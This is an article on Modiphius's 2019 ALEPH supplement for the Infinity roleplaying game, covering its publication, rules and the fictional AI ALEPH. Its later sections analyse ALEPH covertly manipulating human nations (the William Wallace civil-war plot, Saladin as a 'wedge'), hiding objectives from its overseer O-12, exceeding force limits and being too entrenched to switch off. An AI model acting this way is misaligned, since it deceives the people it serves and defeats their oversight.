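# The ALEPH Sourcebook for the Infinity Roleplaying Game

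## The book, its publication and the world it describes

*Infinity: Aleph Supplement* is a softcover book of just over 100 pages for the Infinity Roleplaying Game, a science-fiction tabletop game. The British company Modiphius Entertainment published it in 2019 under licence from Corvus Belli, the Spanish company that owns the Infinity setting. It describes ALEPH, the setting's only legal artificial intelligence. Humans made ALEPH to serve and advise them, and it runs much of daily life on the worlds they have settled.

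In a tabletop role-playing game, a few people tell a story together. Each player speaks for one character and decides what that character tries to do. The Gamemaster describes the world, plays everyone else in it and rules on what happens, and dice settle any attempt whose outcome is in doubt. Infinity uses the 2d20 System, in which a player rolls two twenty-sided dice. According to TechRaptor's review of the core rulebook, each die that lands under the sum of the character's attribute and skill counts as a success. Harder tasks need more successes. Any left over become Momentum, which the players can spend later on extra dice, more damage or finishing a job faster. The Gamemaster has a matching reserve, Heat, which grows when players buy extra dice or react to an opponent's move. Fighting, persuasion and hacking, called Warfare, Psywar and Infowar, all use these rules, so one player's hacker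 can shut down a fleeing ship while the others give covering fire.

Infinity's core rulebook contains what a group of players needs to start. It has more than 500 pages, and the trade news site ICv2 lists among its contents a full chronology of the setting, background on ten factions, descriptions of the major worlds, and the Lifepath, a step-by-step procedure for creating a character's history and abilities. A faction sourcebook is a shorter companion for people who already own the core rulebook. It gives more of one faction's history and adds characters, equipment and opponents. The ALEPH book is a faction sourcebook, although its "faction" is a single machine intelligence together with its fragments, agents and soldiers.

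### From a home campaign to a licensed game

Infinity started as a role-playing game that a group of friends made for themselves, according to TechRaptor. Corvus Belli released the setting to the public in 2005 as a wargame in which two players move small metal soldiers around a model battlefield. Another company, Modiphius, which Chris and Rita Birch founded in 2012, raised the money for the published role-playing game on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2015, according to Tribality's *Corvus Belli’s Infinity the Roleplaying Game* (2018).

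Justin Alexander, whom Modiphius had first hired to write a single campaign (a long connected series of adventures), became the game's lead developer that summer. In *Infinity*, Alexander (2023) recalled that Chris Birch offered him the larger job at the end of a games convention, and that the Kickstarter, rebuilt around his plan for the whole range of books, opened within days. He described it as the largest Kickstarter up to then for the first edition of a role-playing game. Its success committed Modiphius to a very long list of supplements, and the work went slowly. Modiphius did not put the core rulebook on sale as a PDF until January 2018, alongside a player's guide and two books of adventures, according to its announcement, *Corvus Belli's Infinity RPG Launches in PDF* (2018).

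### The Human Sphere, its government and its machine

The game is set about 175 years from now. Humanity has settled twelve worlds, according to ICv2's summary of the core rulebook, and together they are called the Human Sphere. Large trading ships travel between them through wormholes, on looping routes called Circulars.

Old countries have merged into a few rival powers. TechRaptor, again working from the core rulebook, ranks PanOceania first for strength and technology and names Yu Jing, a united Far East, as its challenger. Haqqislam grew out of the Islamic nations and values humanism and the search for knowledge. The Ariadnans descend from Russian, French, Scottish and American travellers on a ship that everyone else thought lost. The Nomads live on giant ships, follow their own ideals, and are the human nation most hostile to ALEPH.

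O-12, the successor to the United Nations, stands above these powers. Bleeding Cool's *Modiphius Aims for New 'Infinity' RPG Releases in April* describes it as having more autonomy than the United Nations ever had, and more power to enforce its decisions. Corvus Belli's own setting text, *ALEPH*, goes further and gives O-12 full jurisdiction over the Human Sphere. Its senate, high court and specialised bureaus are all on the planet Concilium Prima, where it decides the laws that the great powers must follow. O-12 is therefore an overarching government, above nations that keep their own armies and continue to scheme against each other.

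ALEPH works for that government, under its supervision, as an administrator, adviser and enforcer. The wargame's faction text, reprinted in Noble Knight Games' *Infinity*, puts the data networks and technological systems of the whole Human Sphere under ALEPH's control. According to the summary in Bell of Lost Souls' *Aleph*, ALEPH can work out an answer to anything from an engineering drawing to a long-range political problem, which scientists and politicians then consider and often adopt. The plainest account of its enforcement role is a player's interpretation in *Aleph Lore FAQs*, a thread on Corvus Belli's forum. The player describes a police-like branch of ALEPH's forces that enforces whatever laws humans have given it, including the Sole AI law, which forbids any artificial intelligence other than ALEPH.

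None of these texts quite supports reading this as rule by machine. ALEPH passes no laws and, according to Bell of Lost Souls, has no money or possessions. But according to the wargame text, the Sphere's political and economic systems would also collapse almost at once without it. So O-12 governs through systems it does not run. The sources describe the relationship slightly differently. Corvus Belli puts ALEPH under O-12's supervision, while the sales description of a later Modiphius book, in EPN Games' *Infinity RPG 0-12 Files Supplement*, has O-12 "partnered" with it.

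The outside threat is another artificial intelligence, the alien Evolved Intelligence. It commands the Combined Army, a coalition of alien species that is invading the Human Sphere. Humanity has one alien ally against it, the Tohaa. ALEPH also fights the invasion, chiefly through the Steel Phalanx, an assault force whose members have names from Greek myth. Corvus Belli presents the war between the two intelligences as a personal duel.

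### One book under several names

The best authority for the book's title is the catalogue page of its publisher, Modiphius, which lists it as *Infinity: Aleph Supplement*. The description on that page calls it "this sourcebook", and Modiphius used both "ALEPH sourcebook" and "Aleph Faction Book" in messages to Kickstarter backers. "ALEPH Sourcebook" is a fair name, but a reader who wants to buy a copy is better off searching for the catalogue title or, preferably, the ISBN, 9781912200337.

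The French shop Philibert's page, *Infinity RPG*, lists that ISBN, the product code MUH050225 and a length of 116 pages. iMusic's Norwegian page, *Infinity Aleph Infinity RPG Supp*, lists the same ISBN but 110 pages. Neither shop explains its figure, but the shared ISBN means they are selling the same edition, and the most likely explanation is that they count covers or unnumbered pages differently.

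### When it came out

Modiphius gives no publication date in its catalogue, but the date can be estimated fairly closely from its letters to backers. The May 2017 release plan in Modiphius' *Corvus Belli's INFINITY Roleplaying Game* (2017) put the ALEPH book in the second of three shipping waves. The manuscript was complete by January 2018, according to Modiphius' *Corvus Belli's INFINITY Roleplaying Game* (2018). It then waited in a queue for most of the year. In July Modiphius thought layout could begin as soon as the PanOceania book was done, but in October the ALEPH book was still "mostly approved, adding some content".

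Backers received a preview PDF of the laid-out book on 11 December 2018, with two pages at the front left blank for art, and had ten days to report mistakes. On 8 February 2019, Modiphius announced in *Corvus Belli's INFINITY Roleplaying Game* (2019) that it would print the ALEPH and Nomads books together. In March it listed both in the coming shipment. By 17 April, half of that shipment had left the warehouse and the rest was to follow within the week, according to Modiphius' *The official roleplaying game based on Corvus Belli's sci-fi skirmish game INFINITY* (2019). Modiphius did not name the ALEPH book in that message, but backers very probably had printed copies in April 2019.

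Everyone else waited longer for the book. iMusic gives 25 June 2019 as the publication date. An undated ICv2 notice is consistent with that date. It announced the book as "coming soon" at $19.99, together with two decks of cards. One of these, the Wilderness of Mirrors deck, was still getting its last changes in February and was finished by mid-April. The other announcement, Bell of Lost Souls' *Unleash The Power Of Humanity With New Infinity RPG Supplements*, gives the same price and treats the book as released. Its only clue to a date is a mention of Corvus Belli's board game Defiance as upcoming, which is compatible with 2019 but doesn't narrow the date further.

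Players' posts in *Next books to drop*, a thread on Modiphius's forum, place the public PDF's release in August or September 2019. One participant had seen the ALEPH book at Gen Con, the American games convention held each summer, and another then reported that it had gone on sale at the online shop DriveThruRPG a day or two before. A later post mentions that the Yu Jing book has reached print, which Modiphius announced on 20 September 2019. The year of publication is therefore 2019 whichever event counts as publication, and the June date is the best single date for the printed book's arrival in shops.

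### Who wrote it, and who had to agree

Neither Modiphius's catalogue page nor the shops' entries list a writer. In May 2017, when Alexander, the line developer in charge of the whole Infinity range, was falling behind, Modiphius assigned two colleagues, Benn and Marc, to manage the writers of the second-wave books. They therefore supervised the ALEPH book at that stage, but this does not mean they wrote it. Benn Graybeaton later took over from Alexander as line developer, a role confirmed by Nightfall Games, his later employer.

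Gutier Lusquiños Rodríguez, one of the wargame's creators, read the role-playing game's manuscripts for Corvus Belli. A reviewer named Ian first checked the ALEPH text against the established facts of the setting, and Gutier then had to approve it. After editing and layout, Corvus Belli also approved the pages.

While the core rulebook was in its final proofs, Corvus Belli asked for changes to passages it had already approved, apparently because it had since revised its own material. Two chapters needed rewriting to include newly revealed parts of the setting. By June 2019 Marc and Gutier had thirteen books to work through, which Modiphius estimated at about 1,456 pages and almost a million words.

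The supplement carries a good deal of weight as a source on ALEPH. It is licensed work by another company's writers, but Corvus Belli, which owns the setting, read it and could refuse it. Players' forum theories don't go through that review. The approval applies to the setting as it stood in 2018, and Corvus Belli has kept developing Infinity since then. Modiphius had to resubmit its outline for the O-12 book in 2019 to keep up. Where the supplement and a newer Corvus Belli text disagree about ALEPH, the setting may have changed after 2018.

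### What is in it

The following account of the ALEPH book's contents is based on the sales description on Modiphius's catalogue page, which has a few paragraphs and four bullet points. For the Gamemaster's Guide, another book in the range, Modiphius had given backers a summary of each of the twelve chapters.

According to Modiphius, the book begins with ALEPH's inner workings. This part covers ALEPH's history, which goes back to an undertaking called Project Toth, its Aspects (fragments of ALEPH with their own personalities), and some "new insights and allies". The book then provides Lifepaths for artificial characters, whether part of ALEPH or independent of it, and for humans and posthumans with some connection to it. The third part covers equipment and opponents, including armour and weapons specific to ALEPH, game statistics for several unique adversaries, and new Lhosts, which are manufactured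 bodies that can hold a stored or artificial personality.

The last item is advice for the Gamemaster on running campaigns about the Special Situations Section, ALEPH's military and covert arm, along with advanced Infowar techniques, the only part Modiphius calls a chapter. In the description, Modiphius also promises "fresh perspectives on the AI's agenda" and names ALEPH's opponents as Nomads, rogue artificial intelligences and the Evolved Intelligence. The text has at least one misprint, in a sentence about Nomads infiltrating "MATA". The version reproduced by Miniature Market has Maya, the Human Sphere's shared data network, which fits the context.

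Published opinions of the book are few and short. A customer of L'Imaginaire, a games shop, praised the layout in 2023 and was planning a character with the new Lifepaths. A buyer at Philibert, writing in French in 2022, called ALEPH a nice Skynet, referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. That buyer thought a group could manage without the supplement until the players started asking the Gamemaster important questions about ALEPH.

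## Playing a part of ALEPH or a recreated historical figure

The core rulebook already lets people play a fragment of ALEPH or a famous person whom ALEPH has recreated. Such a character uses the same dice as a human soldier or journalist. *Introduction*, which opens Tsilkani's long forum review of the core rulebook, explains these rules in detail and then gives a worked example.

Every character has seven attributes, such as Intelligence and Willpower, and there are 24 skills, each with two ratings. Expertise measures how well the character has mastered the skill, and Focus measures discipline and insight. The player adds Expertise to an attribute to get the target number, then rolls two dice. A die at or under the target number scores one success, or two if it is also at or under the Focus rating. The difficulty is the number of successes needed, from 0 to 5, with 1 as average. A 20 on any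 die causes a Complication, or new problem, but can't turn a success into a failure.

### Where ALEPH changes the Lifepath

The nine steps of the Lifepath cover the character's starting attributes, faction and heritage, homeworld, social status, an event in youth, education, an event in adolescence, two to four careers, and final adjustments. By default, the player rolls dice for nearly all of this and has five Life Points for overruling or rerolling the results. Alternatively, the Gamemaster can let players skip the dice and build a character with twelve Life Points. According to Tsilkani, the rulebook suggests the second method for recreating a particular historical person.

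ALEPH becomes an option at the second step of character creation. Heritage is where a character comes from, and faction is whom the character serves now. The two are usually the same. A player who rolls or chooses ALEPH as heritage can make the character an Aspect or a Recreation.

The core rules give an Aspect autonomy, though players in *Aleph Lore FAQs* interpret it as still part of the larger whole. An Aspect whose faction is anything other than ALEPH is a renegade, and the core rules class it as an outlaw AI. This can happen at the second step, where one possible result is defection. It can apparently also happen later, because a character who rolls on another faction's career table has a one in twenty chance of defecting to that faction. On a literal reading, a law-abiding Aspect could therefore become an outlaw partway through its backstory.

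It is normal for a Recreation to work for someone other than ALEPH. The player rolls for or chooses the faction ALEPH made the character for, and the character starts the game owing that faction 50 Assets, the resources used for expensive purchases. A new character has Assets equal to their Personality score, plus any windfalls from the Lifepath. The three characters in Tsilkani's review ended up with between 13 and 17, so 50 is a heavy debt, and the rules don't allow a player to pay it off with starting Assets.

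The remaining steps hardly change. Players still roll for a Recreation's childhood, school and career, but the results represent the simulated memories that went into its personality.

### Zamenhof, remade for O-12

One of the review's readers proposed L. L. Zamenhof, the doctor who invented Esperanto. Tsilkani built the character with the twelve-point method and spent the first point to have ALEPH create him for O-12. This Zamenhof grew up in a happy middle-class home on Concilium, had a scientific education, and attracted media attention as a teenager for a project like Esperanto. He then worked as a doctor for three two-year periods. He speaks eight languages, including Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese, and has 14 Assets and a debt of 50.

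Suppose that he has to treat a badly wounded colleague and the Gamemaster sets the difficulty at 2. His Intelligence is 12 and his Medicine expertise is 3, so the target number is 15. His Medicine focus is also 3. A single die then has three possible results:

| Die shows | Successes | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 15% |
| 4 to 15 | 1 | 60% |
| 16 to 20 | 0 | 25% |

With two dice, he falls short if both score nothing (0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%) or if one scores a single success and the other scores nothing (2 × 0.60 × 0.25, or 30%). His chance of getting at least two successes is therefore about 64%. Without any focus, he would need 15 or less on both dice, and the chance would be about 56%.

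If the players have a point of Momentum saved, they can spend it to give him a third die. This raises his chance of passing to about 87%, but it also raises the risk of rolling at least one 20 from just under 10% to about 14%. An Infinity Point is rarer and more powerful. It lets the player add an extra die already set to 1, which counts as two successes because Zamenhof has some focus in Medicine, so he passes before anyone rolls.

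A human doctor with the same ratings would have the same odds, but the core rules also give a Recreation a creditor and a past that may never have happened. How much these matter in play is largely up to the Gamemaster.

### Agents with a second set of orders

They matter more in Wilderness of Mirrors, the campaign that the core rulebook assumes. All the players' characters work for Bureau Noir, the secret service of O-12, which recruits from every faction. The Bureau gives them a shared mission, but each character's old faction may also assign a covert objective, and these objectives often conflict with each other and with the mission. Tsilkani liked that this gave such a mixed group a reason to work together, but thought it would only suit players who can take a little antagonism without getting upset. A group can also run a campaign in which everyone belongs to the same faction.

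An Aspect loyal to ALEPH takes secret orders from ALEPH while working for O-12, the government that is supposed to supervise ALEPH. This makes its position odder than that of most of its colleagues, such as a PanOceanian agent with secret orders from PanOceania, who is an ordinary double agent. ALEPH has chosen not to tell Bureau Noir about the Aspect's objective, so the Gamemaster has to decide what ALEPH would want to hide from O-12, and why, even in a campaign that isn't otherwise about ALEPH's motives.

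A renegade Aspect hardly needs a covert objective, since it already has to hide that it works for O-12 in breach of the Sole AI law. Zamenhof's faction, by contrast, is O-12, which is also his employer, his creditor and the source of any private orders. To give him divided loyalties, a Gamemaster would have to bring ALEPH back in, perhaps through the memories it gave him. The Gamemaster would have to invent this, but it would fit fairly naturally.

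### What the supplement adds

Under the core rules, players create an Aspect using the ordinary Lifepath with a few small changes. The supplement's Lifepaths for AIs outside ALEPH should give a renegade AI a more suitable history than one designed for a human runaway.

Posthumans also get Lifepaths. According to the players' FAQ, they are people who have moved entirely into ALEPH's network and no longer have any one body. To act in the physical world, a posthuman takes control of a Proxy, a type of Lhost adapted for the purpose. In the wargame, a posthuman can use any Proxy the player has bought for the army.

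The supplement's new Lhosts matter because the core rules tie part of a character's ability to the body. Every attribute starts at 7. If a player raises Brawn to 9 in the first step of the Lifepath, the character loses the extra 2 points on moving to another body. A character can also die during the Lifepath, and the standard replacement body lowers every attribute by 1 unless the player spends a Life Point on a better one. A character who expects to change bodies, as a posthuman surely would, has good reason to want more Lhosts to choose from.

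The advice on Special Situations Section campaigns offers an alternative to Bureau Noir. The section fights the Combined Army and hunts the makers of other artificial intelligences, according to Corvus Belli's faction text in Brückenkopf's *ALEPH in Operation Blackwind* (2022). Its two best-known branches would make for very different games. Corvus Belli describes the Operations Subsection as a small roster of agents who can work alone, in remote places and without support, while the Steel Phalanx carries out brutal direct assaults. A group of four or five players fits more easily into the Phalanx, and Modiphius does call the section's campaigns "high-action". Because every character would answer to ALEPH, the conflicting orders of Wilderness of Mirrors would presumably matter less.

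The supplement's infowar chapter adds to core rules that treat a hacking attack much like a gunshot. According to the *Infinity Cheat Sheet v3.2*, a rules summary on Justin Alexander's website, The Alexandrian, a target suffers harm when an attack does five or more points of damage or when the target's stress track runs out. Harm from a gun is called a Wound, and harm from a hacker is called a Breach. After four Breaches, a character must spend an Infinity Point to do anything on a network. A fifth Breach means the attacker has destroyed the system or taken it over, and a fifth Wound kills a character.

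### Legends made to order

The players' FAQ calls Recreations "legends personified". In this interpretation, ALEPH makes a new personality and gives it the traits found in the old stories and, more importantly, the traits that people in the Human Sphere expect. ALEPH doesn't look for genetic traces of the original, and it doesn't matter whether Achilles, for example, ever existed.

Corvus Belli's own background texts, which shops print alongside its miniatures of the best-known Recreations, largely support this. The Recreations they describe are more like products designed for a purpose than historical people brought back to life. According to Game Nerdz's *Jeanne d'Arc (Multi Rifle)*, PanOceania's analysts chose Joan of Arc because they thought troops from a Christian background would respond well to her. Her tactical abilities far exceed those of the historical Joan. According to Incom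 Gaming's *Saladin, Liaison Officer (Combi Rifle)*, ALEPH wanted Saladin to combine the strategic knowledge of its Sun Tze with the charisma of its Joan.

A character can also have a legendary name without being a Recreation. A participant in the FAQ thread quotes a setting text about Ajax, one of ALEPH's soldiers, who began as Glaboros DG-056 and earned the nickname in combat.

Five Recreations show how differently these projects can start and end:

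| Recreation | Who wanted it | Whom it serves now |
|---|---|---|
| Joan of Arc | PanOceania | PanOceania's Military Orders |
| Sun Tze | Yu Jing's High Command | Yu Jing |
| Saladin | ALEPH | Haqqislam |
| William Wallace | ALEPH | Caledonia, the Scottish part of Ariadna |
| Musashi | VissioRama, an entertainment network | Whoever pays |

The players' FAQ gets the outline of most of these stories right, but it is often kinder to ALEPH than Corvus Belli is. (Its compiler posts under the title "Aleph Cultural Atache".)

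The sources differ slightly on Joan. According to the FAQ, the NeoVatican, the setting's Catholic authority, requested her recreation, while Corvus Belli's text places the project under PanOceania. Another participant names both, which may well be right, since Joan trained by the methods of PanOceania's religious Military Orders and then joined one of them, the Hospitallers. She had to work her way up from the lowest rank.

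In the text printed by Miniature Market, Yu Jing's High Command asked ALEPH for Sun Tze. It wanted an answer to PanOceania's Joan, but one who could produce victories from behind the scenes as a strategist. Corvus Belli has kept to this version. In the text for a new miniature, in Asmodee Canada's *Sun Tze (Thunderbolt, Light Shotgun)* (2026), the High Command also commissions him from ALEPH. This corrects the FAQ, which presents him as something ALEPH provided to Yu Jing to balance the gift of Joan to PanOceania. ALEPH had already filled an order from PanOceania, and Yu Jing then sought the balance by placing its own.

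The FAQ describes Saladin as a gift meant to improve relations with Haqqislam, while Incom Gaming's text calls him ALEPH's "wedge" into Haqqislamite society. ALEPH had failed there once before, with a Recreation of the physician Avicenna, and had put the Saladin project on hold. When the war against the Combined Army created a need for officers who could coordinate troops from several nations, Bureau Aegis, an O-12 department, set up a corps of liaison officers, and ALEPH used it to get Saladin into Haqqislam. Haqqislam's war office accepted him because the military situation was desperate. The leader of the Hassassins, a Haqqislamite sect, objected unsuccessfully and now keeps a team beside Saladin with orders to kill him at the first suspicion of treason. The FAQ says only that Hassassins guard him.

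The wedge seems to have worked, though perhaps more for Haqqislam's benefit than ALEPH's. According to Corvus Belli's *Saladin, O-12 Liaison Officer (Combi Rifle)*, Saladin has served so loyally for so many years that people seem to have forgotten he was on loan. He now belongs fully to Haqqislam's command, and his work for the Bureau has become secondary.

Musashi, the Japanese swordsman, is the one purely commercial project. VissioRama ordered him as a new star for Aristeia!, a televised duelling sport, and changed the spelling to "Mushashi" to avoid legal trouble. The FAQ describes him as a publicity failure from which ALEPH learned to follow modern expectations rather than old accounts. In The Hidden Lair's *Miyamoto Mushashi Aristeia! Outfit*, however, the network had asked for a modern twist from the start, and the show was an immediate hit. Ratings later fell because Musashi was solemn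 and ended his fights too quickly to be entertaining. VissioRama then asked for someone to erase his personality and write a flashier one. A hacker who admired him warned him, and he fled.

He is now a mercenary, wanted for the murder of several Aspects among other things, and he deeply hates ALEPH. Corvus Belli's *Miyamoto Mushashi Aristeia! outfit* recommends that wargamers use his miniature in the Japanese Secessionist Army, but this is no evidence of a lasting allegiance. VissioRama is also pursuing him for breach of contract. Of anything in the five stories, that claim comes closest to the role-playing game's 50 Asset debt, the idea that a Recreation owes something to the customer who ordered it.

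### What Wallace was for

The players disagreed most about William Wallace. In the FAQ, ALEPH sends him to Caledonia to improve relations. One participant, Arkhos94, objected that his purpose was to start a revolt for Caledonian independence and throw the planet into chaos. Another, xagroth, had called the project an attempt to approach Ariadna and defended that description, saying ALEPH wanted to end the fighting among the Caledonian clans in a way that would lead them to accept its rule.

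Corvus Belli's text shows that Arkhos94 was right. According to Incom Gaming's *William Wallace (EXP CCW)*, Wallace was meant to stir up Caledonian nationalism and push the Caledonians to conquer their neighbours. The resulting civil war would weaken Ariadna and discredit it before O-12, allowing PanOceania and Yu Jing to move in on the resource-rich planet. This plan is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's friendlier explanation that Wallace was meant to improve relations. The FAQ's compiler, who last edited the post in November 2019, wrote that it now incorporated the other participants' comments, but it still included that explanation.

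The plan failed almost at once. Wallace's capsule flew into an electrical storm and crashed about 500 kilometres off target, in the territory of the hostile Antipodes. A head wound destroyed his link to ALEPH and much of his memory. He killed many Antipodes as he wandered, until Caledonian hunters took him in. The Antipodes attacked the town sheltering him in revenge for the killings, and he became a hero by leading its defence.

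The FAQ's suspicion of Nomad interference has some basis, but the Nomads got involved only after the crash. An agent of their intelligence service, the Black Hand, identified Wallace when the Caledonian clans asked for advice. Nomad technicians then used what they had learned from Avicenna to remove every system in him that depended on ALEPH. By then Wallace did not want to recover his mission or return to ALEPH's control. He has served in the Caledonian army ever since, though he was so distrusted at first that champions from most of the major clans challenged him to duels.

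The role-playing game's debt rule also suits him badly. A player who built him under the rules would owe 50 Assets to Ariadna, even though Ariadna never ordered his recreation and was the target of the operation.

It is less certain who else was behind the plan. In Incom Gaming's version, ALEPH developed the project privately with the support of PanOceania and Yu Jing. Abyss Game Store's *William Wallace (280142)* words the story differently, and the two powers would still have gained from the civil war but are not described as backers. In that version, ALEPH may have acted without the two governments rather than conspiring with them against a third.

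## ALEPH's duties, its overseers and its suspected motives

William Wallace's mission is hard to reconcile with the job that humans gave ALEPH. An adviser that plans a civil war among the people it advises has either interpreted its instructions too broadly or received very strange ones. Which is more likely depends on ALEPH's ordinary duties and on who can stop it.

### The ordinary work

Sephyr, a contributor to Bell of Lost Souls, listed these duties in a 2014 article on the wargame's factions. ALEPH has a part in communications, power supply, travel between the stars on the Circulars, the Maya network and resurrection. *Aleph*, a 2013 article by Andrew Howell for the same site, adds payments and broadcasting. Both articles are fan journalism about Corvus Belli's setting. They broadly agree, but neither writer explains how much of each system ALEPH runs by itself.

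Resurrection depends on the Cube, an implant that keeps a running copy of its owner's personality. After the owner dies, technicians can load the copy into a new body. The core rulebook treats trouble with Cubes as an ordinary misfortune, and Tsilkani shows that during the Lifepath a character's Cube can be stolen or a relative's can become corrupted. ALEPH maintains the service but doesn't always choose who benefits. According to Sephyr, the Catholic Church controls resurrection in PanOceania and excludes part of the population.

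ALEPH's forces do much more than fight the Combined Army. According to Sephyr, the Special Situations Section lends troops to friendly powers and carries out its own missions to strengthen or weaken particular factions. Wallace's mission was therefore of the same kind, though extreme in scale. Howell says only the Nomads and Ariadna are truly independent of ALEPH, which may be why ALEPH went to so much trouble over Ariadna.

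### Who can stop it

Bureau Toth, the O-12 department that oversees ALEPH, shares its name with Project Toth, which created ALEPH. The Bureau's staff are human, according to a participant in the players' thread *Aleph Lore FAQs*. It has less power over ALEPH than its role suggests. The Sphere can't function without ALEPH, so the Bureau can hardly threaten to switch it off.

O-12 also has reasons not to restrict ALEPH too much. Sephyr notes that O-12 controls ALEPH but owes much of its influence over the great powers to the services ALEPH provides. If Bureau Toth cut those services back, it would weaken O-12. O-12 is also less neutral than it is meant to be. The Alexandrian notes that the agents of its secret service have divided loyalties. There is no direct evidence that Bureau Toth has the same problem, but it seems unlikely that the factions involved would leave it alone.

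The Utgard accords are the second formal control on ALEPH, though they permit at least as much as they restrict. O-12 gained its power by negotiating treaties after several terrible wars, according to Tsilkani's account of the core rulebook, and it now decides the rules of war and which weapons are lawful, so ALEPH needed such an agreement to have an army. Howell writes that every O-12 nation except the Nomads signed the accords, which gave ALEPH the official right to form a military force. The Nomads called that force a prelude to humanity's subjugation.

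O-12 apparently limits the size of the Operations Subsection, but the players' FAQ says the subsection is probably larger than officially allowed, adding only "but what can you do?" This is a player's guess about a secretive organisation, so it isn't strong evidence of a breach. It shows that someone sympathetic to ALEPH finds a breach easy to believe and not very alarming.

### A law that suits ALEPH

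According to the players' FAQ, humans wanted the Sole AI law because, after making one artificial intelligence successfully, they feared the next might be hostile. They assigned ALEPH and Bureau Toth to enforce it. The compiler sees no sign that ALEPH asked for the law or cares much about it, and also records the Nomads' reply that humans have already made a hostile AI.

The Corvus Belli text that Brückenkopf reprints confirms that ALEPH helps enforce the law, but does not confirm who first wanted it. The text uses the word "persecute" for what the Special Situations Section does to the makers of other AIs. This may be a mistranslation, since the Spanish verb *perseguir* can mean either "persecute" or "pursue". Private hunters do similar work, including Sforza, a bounty hunter mentioned in the FAQ who specialises in illegal AIs and sometimes works with ALEPH's agents.

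In practice, the law reserves full artificial intelligence for ALEPH and whatever remains attached to it. A renegade Aspect counts as an outlaw even though it began as a legal part of ALEPH. The law still allows simpler programs such as the Geist, a semi-intelligent personal assistant. Under the core rules, almost everyone outside Ariadna grows up with one.

The law against other AIs gives ALEPH a monopoly, whoever proposed it. A government that wants an AI's help must turn to ALEPH, whose own soldiers hunt down anyone who tries to build an alternative. O-12 benefits too, because a rival AI would make ALEPH's services less valuable as a source of influence. O-12, which supervises ALEPH, therefore shares its interest in keeping the law. The law also makes supervision harder, since Bureau Toth can't lawfully ask a second AI to check ALEPH's work.

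ALEPH benefits greatly from the law, so it is hard to argue that ALEPH is indifferent to it. But this doesn't prove that ALEPH schemed to get the law passed. People have good reasons to fear a second AI, and the Evolved Intelligence is one of them.

### "Everyone's best friend"

Modiphius makes good use of the law in its sales description of the ALEPH book, which opens with the slogan "There can be only One!" Many readers will know the line from the film *Highlander*, where immortals behead each other until one is left, so it is a strange way to introduce a public servant.

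Modiphius then calls ALEPH humanity's "appointed guardian", which suggests that somebody gave ALEPH the post and could take it back. But Modiphius also says that ALEPH will do everything in its power to protect people, with no mention of permission. The people it protects are those who made it "and continue to work alongside it". A strict reader could conclude that ALEPH doesn't protect anyone who has stopped working alongside it, and the Nomads do appear among its opponents a few lines later.

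Modiphius describes ALEPH as everyone's best friend whether they want it or not, and says the Sole AI law, which rules out any rival AI, will keep it that way. This is the oddest line in the description, because friendship normally requires some choice on both sides and people have none here. Modiphius also credits ALEPH with overseeing the daily functions that give people their accustomed freedoms. This is meant as praise, but it makes those freedoms sound like a service that ALEPH could withdraw.

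The ALEPH Sourcebook openly acknowledges only after all this that not everyone believes ALEPH has humanity's best interests at heart. It then lists the Nomads, rogue AIs and the Evolved Intelligence, and presents ALEPH's army, the Special Situations Section, as the answer to all of them, human sceptics and alien invaders alike.

Taken literally, the description is favorable to ALEPH. Modiphius states in its own voice that ALEPH is loyal and attributes the doubts to ALEPH's enemies. But the sly wording also hints at something less favorable, and the writer, who was selling a book of secrets, had every reason to make a loyal machine sound slightly sinister. The promise of "fresh perspectives on the AI's agenda" implies that ALEPH has an agenda, and the word "perspectives" allows for several conflicting accounts of it.

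Modiphius was much more direct about the alien side. Its description of the Combined Army sourcebook, reprinted in Bell of Lost Souls' *RPG* (2020), states the Evolved Intelligence's goal and promises details of its true nature, drives, ambitions and "trepidations". Modiphius makes no such promise about ALEPH. The available evidence doesn't show whether the ALEPH book or the Gamemaster's Guide ever explains to Gamemasters what ALEPH really wants.

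### Servant or puppeteer

In the core rulebook, according to TechRaptor, humans created ALEPH to help run their scattered societies, and its only aim is to keep a balance among them. Supplying Yu Jing with Sun Tze after PanOceania had received Joan of Arc fits this aim well. Wallace's mission fits only if the balance is just between PanOceania and Yu Jing, with Ariadna as something for them to share.

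Howell offers a simpler argument, made with a good deal of irony, that ALEPH should be trusted because all of its plans have worked. In Corvus Belli's own stories, however, the Avicenna project failed, Musashi ran away and Wallace's capsule crashed. Even a perfect record would not show that ALEPH can be trusted. Sephyr suggests that ALEPH may like humanity and identify with it, may help people only as long as they keep expanding and repairing its systems, or may be working towards greater control. An AI with any of these motives could give excellent advice for decades. An order that ALEPH wanted to refuse would be a better test of its obedience, but neither writer describes one.

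The players' FAQ makes the strongest claim for ALEPH's good intentions. It acknowledges that ALEPH wages war, runs covert operations and bears some responsibility for human deaths, but maintains that everything ALEPH does is meant to improve the lives of people in its care. That claim is consistent with the Wallace project only if a civil war was meant to benefit the Ariadnans.

The Nomads believe that ALEPH has a secret agenda in which humanity is little more than a puppet. Corvus Belli calls their hatred of ALEPH "fierce and unconditional", which makes them less reliable witnesses, since such hatred doesn't depend on what ALEPH has done. Andyman (2013), in *Nomads*, adopts their tone and writes of an oppressive ALEPH and its "puppet nations". The FAQ's compiler, who is unsympathetic to the Nomads, suggests that their rulers find a bogeyman useful for controlling their own population.

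The Nomads may well profit from accusing ALEPH, but they could still be right, just as ALEPH can profit from the Sole AI law without having asked for it. Their best evidence comes from Corvus Belli's background texts on Wallace and Saladin, since both Recreations were attempts to influence a human nation under false pretences. The compiler concedes that ALEPH doesn't want to destroy the Nomads, but believes it wants them within its sphere of influence and is willing to kill some of them in the process.

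The suspicion that ALEPH has a secret agenda is fairly well supported, at least for particular operations. There is less support for the idea that Wallace and Saladin are its puppets, since ALEPH seems to keep losing control of them. Wallace forgot his mission and now fights for the people he was supposed to ruin, while Saladin belongs to Haqqislam's command and is watched by his potential killers.

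Many players settle on a middle reading, in which ALEPH serves humanity but decides for itself what humanity needs and sometimes exceeds its mandate. This explains both the good advice and the plots, and it fits the published stories better than either extreme. But it is almost impossible to disprove, because even if ALEPH ruined a city, players could argue that it was serving humanity in the long run. Corvus Belli also often writes its setting texts from one faction's point of view, so players can dismiss a text that contradicts their reading as biased.

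### The rival that absorbs people

The Evolved Intelligence is an example of a plainly hostile artificial intelligence in this setting. According to Modiphius, it searches for intelligent species, studies them, makes contact and finally absorbs them. It wants knowledge because it hopes to reach Transcendence, a godlike state. Besides waging war, it makes political alliances and will unite with a species peacefully if it can.

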